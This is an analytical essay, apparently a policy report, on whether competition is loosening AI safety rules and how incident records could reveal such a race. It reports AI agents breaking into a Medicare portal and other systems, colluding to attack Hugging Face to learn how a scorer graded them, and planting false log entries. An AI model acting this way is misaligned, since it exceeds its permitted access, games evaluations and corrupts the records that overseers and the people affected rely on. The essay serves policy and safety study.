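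Nevertheless, Illinois made its law stricter than its neighbours' with little resistance. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. Illinois also risked little by going first, because its law applies as broadly as New York's and no large developer is likely to give up Illinois customers to avoid an audit. Other states benefit too, since they can read the published report for free.

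Capitol News Illinois describes the Illinois law as part of a push for a national framework led by states. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but were unwilling to. So Illinois seems to have been trying to fill a gap in federal law, and to lead other states rather than compete with them. In June 2026, Michigan was considering a bill requiring audits, but it was at an early stage and the requirement could be removed, as it was from California's bill.

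Before September 2025 none of these states had a law of this kind, so even the narrowed versions raised the legal minimum. CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed and that the ones that passed mostly require what leading developers already do. Competition may have made the laws weaker, but it has not yet led any state to repeal one.

### The EU delays part of its Act

The EU postponed duties that were already law, which is stronger evidence of loosening than amending a bill. The AI Act treats some uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk, and most duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also gave AI built into regulated products another year, until 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

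The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly on the grounds that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. It also cited competitiveness, presenting the package as a way to cut companies' costs and leave them more time to innovate, after a 2024 report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had warned that heavy regulation was holding Europe back.

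American deregulation came first. President Trump issued an order in January 2025 to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also describes American pressure on allies to loosen their rules. The competitiveness argument may therefore have been partly a response to the United States. But the standards were late for separate reasons, and that alone might have caused a delay.

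Other countries also have less reason to fear this delay than some other kinds of loosening, because a faulty hiring system, like polluted drinking water in Oates's scheme, does mostly local harm. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the Omnibus added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of people.

### Threats to leave

Companies have threatened to leave the EU, but there is little sign that they have done so. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating there if it could not comply with the law. Abiri cites the episode as an example of companies using competition as an argument against regulation. Altman withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI stayed. The EU later adopted rules for general-purpose models, although a threat can affect a law's content without preventing its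 adoption.

In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next image-and-text models from the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable, and it did so. Its main complaint was about data protection law, not the AI Act. The case also doesn't show that another government attracted business by loosening a safety threshold.

There is no evidence that any of these legal changes drew activity from one jurisdiction to another, as loosening does in the three-domain example. That may be because the laws are new, or because they apply wherever a model is sold. But a mistaken fear of losing companies could be enough to make governments loosen their rules, as with Engel's state regulators.

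### Washington and the states

The federal government has pushed hardest for lighter state rules, trying several times to override, or "preempt", state AI laws with a single national rule. The table draws on Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, CSIS, GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

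| Date | Attempt | Effect on state law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Budget bill passed by the House | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation | Senate rejected the ban 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | State AI laws overridden | Withdrawn after public opposition |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Task force to challenge state laws in court; possible loss of federal funds | Signed, but it cannot repeal a state law |
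| March 2026 | White House recommendations | Light national standard in place of state laws | Left to Congress |
| June 2026 | Draft federal bill | State laws on AI development overridden for three years | Not enacted |
| September 2026 | Draft by Senate negotiators | State laws overridden, with new federal duties | Still under negotiation in September |

Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026, so the state laws remained in place. The executive order came shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and the threat of lawsuits or lost funds may have made New York more eager to match California. If so, New York was under pressure from the federal government as well as from a competing state.

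Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of rules has proved costly, confusing and self-defeating for other digital technologies. A single rule would also end competition between states, because none could undercut another. And it would stop a large state from setting policy for the whole country. Critics of Colorado's AI Act, which aims to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, worry that a similar law in California or New York would become a national standard in practice. People in the other states would then live under a rule that their representatives never voted for, which is Revesz's argument for a federal ceiling.

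Opponents reply that the patchwork is much smaller than it sounds. Most state AI bills fail, and many concern things like research funding. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills as evidence that the states were taking 50 different approaches. A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, cited in Commonplace, found that states enacted 276 AI-related laws between 2023 and 2025, and that only 33 of them regulated private companies' development or use of AI. Just three state laws cover frontier models, and a developer can meet most of their requirements with the same documents.

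The stronger objection is that a national rule may cap strictness below the level of the strictest state. Suppose Congress imposed one rule on A, B and C. A strict rule would leave each with 30 and no way to gain by loosening. A loose rule that no state could exceed would leave each with −6. If the three were racing, they would end up at −6 anyway, so the cap would make no difference. But if A were a dominant market that stayed strict, each would get 6 without the cap, so the cap would leave each 12 worse off.

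So a low ceiling on state rules does the most damage where states can resist a race to loosen them, and Illinois's audits suggest that at least some states can. A common floor would prevent the worst outcome and still let Illinois go further. It would not satisfy companies that want a single set of rules, but the cost of differences above the floor may be modest if states keep copying one another.

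The state laws already contain a possible compromise. All three let developers meet state incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act if the federal law also required equivalent audits. This would remove duplicated work without lowering the standard. At the local level, however, California bars new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Illinois reserves regulation of these models to the state.

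Preemption would not necessarily loosen the rules either. The September draft, which Stan describes from a Reuters report, would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. None of the three state laws lets a regulator block a release. But the negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. A federal law could therefore be stricter than Illinois's on releases but weaker on audits, making it hard to say whether the overall standard had risen or fallen.

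### Rivalry with China

Many supporters of lighter rules argue that the United States cannot risk slowing down while it competes with China. On this view, the country that first builds much more capable AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage, so a safeguard that delays American developers is itself a danger. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium said that banning state AI laws would help to win the race.

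Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that a lead in AI will last, that regulation slows innovation a lot, and that moving faster without safeguards makes a country safer. He argues that all three are false.

On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that gives up lasting protections for a lead that disappears within months makes a bad trade. But the same figures could support the opposite conclusion, because with such a small gap the United States could lose its lead after even a short delay. That would worry anyone who thinks a few months at a decisive moment would settle the contest.

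Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes largely from environmental regulation. He cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. He also says that investment flows towards regulated markets, but rich countries tend to have both more investment and more rules, so this does not show that regulation attracts investment. The effect probably depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework, as SB 53 requires, costs a large developer very little. A rule that stopped training until safeguards were ready could delay a developer by months, and in Gan's model the limit on speed lowers the risk most.

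Abiri's argument about security is more persuasive. Weak rules can make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, and later help small groups build biological weapons. In the longer term, he warns, competing countries could deploy systems that nobody can control. A country is still exposed to these dangers if its own companies develop the technology first. Loose security could also make it easier for a rival to steal a model.

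Abiri's conclusion that the only way to win is not to play does not follow if the three-domain example is accurate, because a domain that stays strict alone gets −24 while its two loose rivals get 21 each. His conclusion would hold only if loosening brought much smaller gains. If a lead faded so quickly that loosening brought a domain 10 instead of 30, the domain would still bear 12 of the harm and lose 2 overall, whatever the others did, so staying strict would be the dominant choice. The dispute is therefore mainly a factual one about how long a lead lasts, how much it is worth and how much a particular rule delays it.

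There is also little sign that the United States loosened its rules because China had done so. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, while the United States still has no comparable federal law. American officials mostly fear China's speed, not its low safety standards. The two countries are therefore racing to build more capable AI, which puts pressure on safety rules, rather than loosening their rules in response to each other. This pressure can be just as strong as in a race to loosen rules, and it would continue if China tightened its rules but kept advancing.

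Events in 2026 suggest that rivalry does not always lead to looser rules. After Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House considered requiring a government review before the release of the most capable models. CSIS reports that the order it issued in June made such reviews voluntary. But on 12 June the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the restriction lasted until 1 July. The administration had promised to remove obstacles to AI, but this restriction was a larger obstacle than any in state law.

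## What records would show a race, and do today's AI records show it?

Detecting a race takes dated records, because a single day's rules cannot show which domain changed its threshold first or which followed. Three kinds could help. Saved versions of a threshold text show what the rule was on a given day. Decision records list the test result, the threshold in force, the decision and any waiver. Incident records list harms, near misses and failed safeguards. To compare incident counts between domains, people also need to know the exposure, which is the amount of activity each count covers.

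| Record | Loosening it can reveal | How soon | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated threshold texts | A higher trigger or weaker required safeguards | When the domain publishes the new version | The text can stay the same while enforcement weakens |
| Decision records | Waivers, skipped tests and lenient judgements | As soon as an outsider can read them | The domain chooses which tests to run and which reasons to write down |
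| Incident records with exposure | Any loosening that leads to more harm, even one that nobody wrote down | Usually after years | Counts also depend on how hard people look and how willing they are to report |

Threshold texts are the easiest records to check. Anyone who had saved the previous version of Anthropic's policy could see on 24 February 2026 that the company had removed its promise to pause. But comparing texts would have shown no difference between strict and lenient examiners in American banking, because both used the same rating scale. Comparing texts can also raise false alarms, because a developer may have moved a safeguard to another document or replaced it with a better one.

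Decision records can reveal a loosening of safety rules that doesn't appear in the written policy. Suppose A requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in more than 20% of its attempts at a test attack. A new model succeeds in 30%, and A releases it without the safeguards under a waiver. The written threshold is still 20%, but anyone who reads the record of the decision can see that day that A didn't enforce it.

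These records are also the best place to look for a competitive motive, which dates alone can't establish. A useful record would include the reasons for the decision and what the decision-makers knew about their rivals. They may leave out the rivals if they expect critics or competition lawyers to read the record. They could also run five tests and file only the three with reassuring results.

### How long incident counts take

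Suppose A has loosened its threshold and B has not, and the two are equally active. Models approved in B cause 4 serious incidents a year on average, and models approved in A cause 8. This twofold difference might not show in a single year's records, because incidents happen irregularly. In about 15% of years, A would have no more incidents than B by chance.

If the domains were equally safe, each incident would be equally likely to come from either, so A's expected share would be a half. In fact it is two-thirds. A common standard for telling two such shares apart is a one-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. The number of incidents it needs is roughly

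n = ((1.645 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.842 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2))² ≈ 54

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%. The two domains have 12 incidents a year between them, so the test takes about 4.5 years. If incidents were ten times rarer, it would take 45.

Those figures assume complete reporting. If A records only half of its incidents, both domains show 4 a year, and more years of data will not reveal the difference. If A records only a quarter, it shows 2 and looks safer than B. The counts also depend on how active each domain is. If A were twice as active as B, its 8 incidents would be the same rate per unit of activity as B's 4.

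Events would accumulate faster if near misses counted too. With ten near misses for every serious incident, the domains would reach 54 events in about five months. But near misses are easier to leave out of the records, and both domains would have to agree on what counts as one.

A race also makes lowered thresholds harder to detect. If B lowers its threshold a year after A, and C soon follows, all three will have 8 incidents a year, and comparing them will show no difference. Someone would have to compare each domain with its own past. If B had a long, reliable history of 4 incidents a year, a rise to 8 would show up in slightly over two years. But by then B would be approving more capable models, and people would be using them for more things, so the rise might be unrelated to its threshold.

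### Logs that reveal tampering

Decision records are of limited use if the institution that keeps them can rewrite them after an accident. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it lets outsiders detect it. If A kept such a log, it would work as follows:

1. A puts each record through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code, its hash. Changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same one.
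2. A links the records in a hash chain, in which each new hash covers both the new record and the previous hash: h_k = H(record_k, h_(k−1)). If A later alters record 2 of 100, every hash from h_2 to h_100 changes.
3. A regularly sends the latest hash to outsiders. Otherwise it could alter record 2, recalculate the rest of the chain and pass off the result as the original. If B already holds the old h_100, the new chain will not match it.
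4. For a long log, A can arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which is quicker to check. With four records, A combines the hashes of records 1 and 2 into one hash and those of 3 and 4 into another, then combines these two into a single "root". To prove that record 3 is in the log, A supplies the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of 1 and 2, and B recalculates the root. Even with a million records, B needs only about 20 hashes. A similarly short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.
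5. Outside monitors compare the roots they have received. If A showed B one log and C another, each could look consistent by itself, but the roots would differ.

The web already has a system like this, called Certificate Transparency. Browsers recognise a genuine website by its certificate, which any of many certificate authorities can issue. The weakest authority therefore limits everyone's protection, as the loosest domain does under mutual recognition. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates, based on Merkle trees. Several organisations now run these logs, and anyone can monitor them. In 2015 Google used them to discover that Symantec had issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com.

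Such a log exposes alterations but not omissions, because a record that nobody entered leaves no trace. Certificate Transparency relies on browsers to discourage omissions. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof of submission to the logs, so a certificate authority gains little by hiding one. AI customers have no such check, because a model works just as well if its developer never logged the waiver that allowed its release.

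A log also preserves any false entries written to it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes tamper-evident records of what a company's agents were allowed to do, and the tamper detection worked as designed in a test version. Such records would help to reconstruct an incident, but they would not show whether the company's managers had become more willing to grant permission unless the managers logged their own decisions too.

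### What the law makes developers report

No frontier AI law requires a tamper-evident log, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require incident reports. The EU deadlines below come from its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
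| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly report by the office | No general duty to publish incident reports |

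Most of these duties begin only after someone has been harmed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a developer may know its model has been stolen but have no way of knowing whether the thief has hurt anyone, so it can't tell whether it must report the theft. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, whatever happens to the patient. In California's law, only the clause on deceptive models applies without confirmed harm.

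The laws also treat incidents one at a time, which makes them poorly suited to detecting a race, because a looser threshold would probably cause many minor incidents before it caused a catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that causes documented psychological harm and affects 10,000 people, but falls far short of California's minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. EU financial firms must add up computer failures with the same root cause and report them if the total is large enough. AI developers have no equivalent duty, and none of the three laws requires them to report exposure alongside incidents.

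Better criteria would still miss some incidents. Gomez and colleagues designed their own criteria, with rules for near misses and clusters of related incidents, and applied them to ten cases. Their system escalated five, gave a lower-level alert for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use ricin.

Developers must keep some of the evidence. In California, a developer that redacts a published safety document has to keep the full version for five years. Signatories of the EU code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep their test results for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. An amendment later rewrote much of the act to resemble California's law.

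The EU code's model report is the closest thing to a required decision record. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The AI Office can therefore compare developers, but the public and other governments mostly cannot. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, but doesn't specifically require them to report waivers.

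### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long even a serious failure can stay hidden. In June 2026, while OpenAI was testing an agent with questions about medical spending, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

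The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after reviewing what the company described as billions of test and training runs. The company told the Australian agency on 10 September, another 29 days later. Its email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw it after about 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of it on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

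OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Most of the criticism was about that period, but more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. The government's systems had not detected it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why. OpenAI could find the breach in August only because it had kept records of its old runs.

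No frontier AI law clearly required OpenAI to report the incident to anyone. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and nobody is known to have been hurt. California's clause on deceptive models would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A strict reading of California's law would therefore leave the incident out of the state's figures.

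The delay also affects incident databases. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page dates the case to 18 June, the American date of the breach, but a count of June's incidents made in August would have missed it. The latest months in such a database will look safer than they were, so a recent loosening of safety thresholds is especially hard to see.

Google was also slow to disclose incidents. On 18 September, it acknowledged that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

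### OpenAI's published cases

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most occurred in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four most recently published cases all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

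A graph of these 19 cases would suggest that OpenAI's safety collapsed in May and recovered in July. That may be partly true, since the company has stopped its models from using the live internet during training and tests. But it has also extended its monitoring to all such runs, which should increase the number of incidents it finds, and some incidents from the autumn may still be undiscovered. The cases don't show how much each of these factors affects the pattern.

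OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. It gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour, important changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This policy suits researchers, who learn little from repeated examples of a familiar problem, but it is poorly suited to detecting a race, because a loosened threshold could show up as many such repeats. OpenAI warns that the cases do not reflect how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

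Some incidents have first become public through the press. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

OpenAI's explanation for treating the wiki case differently from July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, rests on how it classified them. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the July case as a security breach, with an established procedure and prompt public disclosure. It classed the wiki case as misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend, for which the industry has no reporting standard. How a developer classifies an incident can therefore determine whether outsiders hear about it.

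### What an outside investigation could establish

The Hugging Face attack produced the most detailed public incident record so far. In August two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a collection of the agents' messages. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, rather than to steal the answers.

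Nobody could have learned this from outside without the transcripts. The investigators estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant agents' message activity. About 7% of the transcripts included false entries that agents had planted as experiments, so a tamper-evident log would have preserved some fabrications. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

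OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, agreed seven questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes a removal. The scope matters more here than the removals, because it excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Those subjects are the most relevant to a loosening of safety thresholds.

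The report does mention one relevant decision. To test GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber skills, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally limit the model's help with cyberattacks. That may have been standard practice for such tests. To know whether OpenAI had loosened its safeguards, one would need the records of earlier tests, the rule in force and the name of whoever approved the exception. None of the seven questions covered these.

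According to The Decoder, METR has called for broader investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. These would reveal much more about causes, but detecting a race would still require similar investigations at several developers.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons to keep poor records, or at least private ones. McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, started work on it in 2018, expecting companies and governments to build a federation of databases and share what they learned. After eight years this had not happened, and companies had not contributed to the database as McGregor had hoped. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) largely blames fear of litigation.

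Someone who sues over a faulty product has to show that it caused harm, and a company's own account of the harm is excellent evidence. Courts can order companies to hand over such accounts. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar cases were waiting. A lawyer at an AI company could reasonably conclude that engineers should write less down.

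McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could well make products safer, but outsiders would see at most the requirements, not the information needed to compare one developer with another.

Reputation has a similar effect. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, of which 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by these counts would make Anthropic look seven times worse than OpenAI and every other developer look free of incidents. A much more likely explanation is that Anthropic described more of its incidents in enough detail for METR to use them. In the A and B example, the domain that reports everything looks worse than the one that reports a quarter,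 and a developer can expect journalists and customers to mistake fuller reporting for a worse record in the same way.

Other industries have tried to remove these penalties. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare 11 reporting systems, most of them American, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Pilots who report a safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System get some protection from lawsuits and from penalties such as losing their licence, and the public sees only anonymised reports. Even with such protections, voluntary systems can miss many events, so Gailmard and colleagues recommend compulsory reports for a narrow group of severe events and voluntary ones for the rest.

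Engineers can learn from anonymous reports of failures, but nobody can use them to tell whether one domain is becoming laxer than another, which is what would reveal a race. California's yearly summaries will have this limitation. A regulator could keep the names and compare the domains itself, if developers still trusted it enough to report.

### Counting different things

Even developers willing to report incidents would struggle to produce comparable figures, because experts disagree about what counts as an incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025. They disagreed over whether an incident must involve actual harm, whether deliberate misuse counts, and whether to include gradual effects on society. A domain that counts near misses could easily report ten times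 as many incidents as one that doesn't.

The problem already affects published data on mental health. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Gomez and colleagues point out that the two categories overlap but are not the same. The figures also measure exposure differently, because OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations.

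The developers' figures are still more useful than a bare list of incidents because each includes a denominator. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harms the way banks monitor fraud, by setting a normal level and investigating when losses rise above it. This method could detect a loosening of thresholds even if it caused no single dramatic incident. It would need common categories, which banks agreed on before they could compare their losses. Agarwal and Nene propose a common standard of this kind for India, and H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms for the United States.

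Developers and their customers also hold different parts of the evidence. According to The Future Society's summary, a developer knows how its model works, while the company using it sees how the model affects the public, and confidentiality clauses often stop them from sharing data. Each can plausibly blame the other when something goes wrong.

Public databases mostly have to rely on the press. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry on the July attacks, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of a news article. Such databases are good for finding individual cases, but their totals partly reflect what journalists find interesting.

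### Could anyone detect a race now?

Outsiders can detect a race in published thresholds if the developers are candid. They could do so in February 2026 because Anthropic published both versions of its policy and cited competitors as one reason for the change. If it had not mentioned competitors, outsiders would still have seen the loosening but would have had much weaker grounds for calling it a race.

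A race in enforcement would probably go unnoticed. To find one, somebody would need several years of decision records from at least two domains, and permission to compare them. The European Commission is the best placed, since it receives model reports from several leading developers. But it has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026, and developers write the reports themselves. METR has seen Anthropic's unredacted risk report and OpenAI's transcripts, though on terms agreed separately with each company. Neither the Commission nor METR has close to the 35 years of enforcement data that Konisky and Woods used to find a race among American states.

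Incident records are too incomplete to make up for this. California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027, and New York's act has not yet taken effect. The public lists depend on what developers choose to disclose, and they lack common definitions and figures for how much each system is used. If OpenAI published twice as many cases next year, outsiders could not tell whether it had loosened its limits, improved its monitoring or become more honest.

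## Why does seeing a race not stop it?

If A, B and C could see each other's threshold changes on the day they happened, their payoffs would stay the same. Each domain would still gain 18 by loosening, whatever the others did, so all three would loosen. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment behaved similarly, playing Unsafe more often after their rival had.

That result holds for a single decision. Domains that face the same choice every quarter can punish a rival for lowering its safety threshold, so it matters how soon they find out.

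### How long a lag restraint can survive

Suppose each domain promises to stay strict until it learns that another has loosened, and then to loosen for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. While all three keep the promise, each gets 30 a quarter. If A loosens in secret, it gets 48 a quarter for the k quarters before B and C find out, and −6 a quarter from then on.

A payoff next year counts for less than the same payoff now. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of payoff a quarter from now. Impatience lowers it, and so does any chance that the game will end. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that someone wins the market for good, that alone brings δ down to 0.9. As a weighted average per quarter, loosening is worth

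48 × (1 − δ^k) − 6 × δ^k = 48 − 54δ^k

to A, because the first k quarters carry a share 1 − δ^k of the total weight. Restraint is worth 30, so A stays strict only if

δ^k ≥ 1/3.

When δ is 0.9, restraint holds with a detection lag of 10 quarters (0.9^10 is about 0.35) but not 11 (about 0.31). Detection from the incident counts in the previous section took about 18 quarters. At that lag, A can expect an average of about 40 from loosening, so it loosens even though it knows that B and C will eventually find out and retaliate. More patient domains could tolerate that delay, since restraint holds for lags of up to 21 quarters when δ is 0.95. If δ is below 1/3, restraint fails even with a lag of one quarter.

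Rivals can respond immediately when a domain changes its written threshold, but they may need up to four or five quarters to respond to a waiver that a yearly audit exposes. The threat of retaliation therefore deters open changes most effectively, which gives a domain under pressure a reason to keep its written threshold and relax enforcement instead.

The argument also assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. If all three knew that the twelfth quarter was the last, nobody could punish loosening in that quarter, so all would loosen then. Restraint in the eleventh quarter could not prevent that, so all would loosen in the eleventh too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. Developers who expect a single winner within a year or two, as in Gan's model, are close to this position.

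### Retaliation and false alarms

The threat to loosen is credible because loosening is B's best choice once A has loosened. But carrying out the threat means joining the race it was meant to deter. All three domains would rather forgive A and go back to 30, and if A expects them to do so, the threat no longer deters A.

Retaliation can also hurt a domain that has done nothing. If B finds out before C does and loosens at once, A and B get 21 each while C gets −24.

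Shorter retaliation does less damage, but a longer lag requires longer retaliation. With δ at 0.9 and a lag of one quarter, one quarter of racing is enough to leave A worse off for loosening. With a lag of one year it takes three quarters, and with a lag of two years it takes eleven.

So far B has known for certain that A loosened. In practice B may notice only that it is losing business, which could also be due to a fall in demand. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in cartels, whose members agree to sell less to keep the price up. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its partners sell. The firms can hold the cartel together by starting a price war whenever the price drops below a set level. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this but must start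 the price war anyway, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

Suppose a real loosening always shows up within a quarter, but a false alarm also occurs in 5% of quarters. If retaliation is permanent, a false alarm will push A, B and C into a permanent race after five years on average, even though none of them cheated. If retaliation lasts one quarter, they race in only about one quarter in 21. Incident counts are a poor basis for retaliation because they are slow and noisy. Because they are slow, retaliation has to last longer to deter cheating, which makes each false alarm more harmful.

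### Racing and pacing in full view

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without being forced to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and each can see what the other has done. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is level with safety or behind it. Once it moves ahead, both firms run a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. Until then, firm i earns

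e^(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability and A_j its rival's. The parameter α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

The firms can race forever, or they can pace, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Their choice depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster at which racing would have the same value to them as it actually has.

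| Effective hazard | Equilibrium with full visibility |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing is impossible |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, each firm prefers a joint race to joint restraint. Each can also secure at least the joint-race payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so no threat can hold them to a slower pace. Better information doesn't help, because the firms already have the outcome they prefer. Fudenberg and Koh also rule out temporary slowdowns if the discount rate plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 when α is 2 and β is 1.

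A hazard can be "low" in this sense and still be terrible for everyone else, because the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also counted society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

In the middle range both firms prefer pacing, but a firm whose rival will race regardless does better to race too. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. A firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. If it expected the rival to pace after catching up, it would slow down. Both firms can see everything in either case, so the outcome depends on what they expect each other to do, as with depositors in a bank run. A grim trigger like the one for A, B and C can support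 pacing here.

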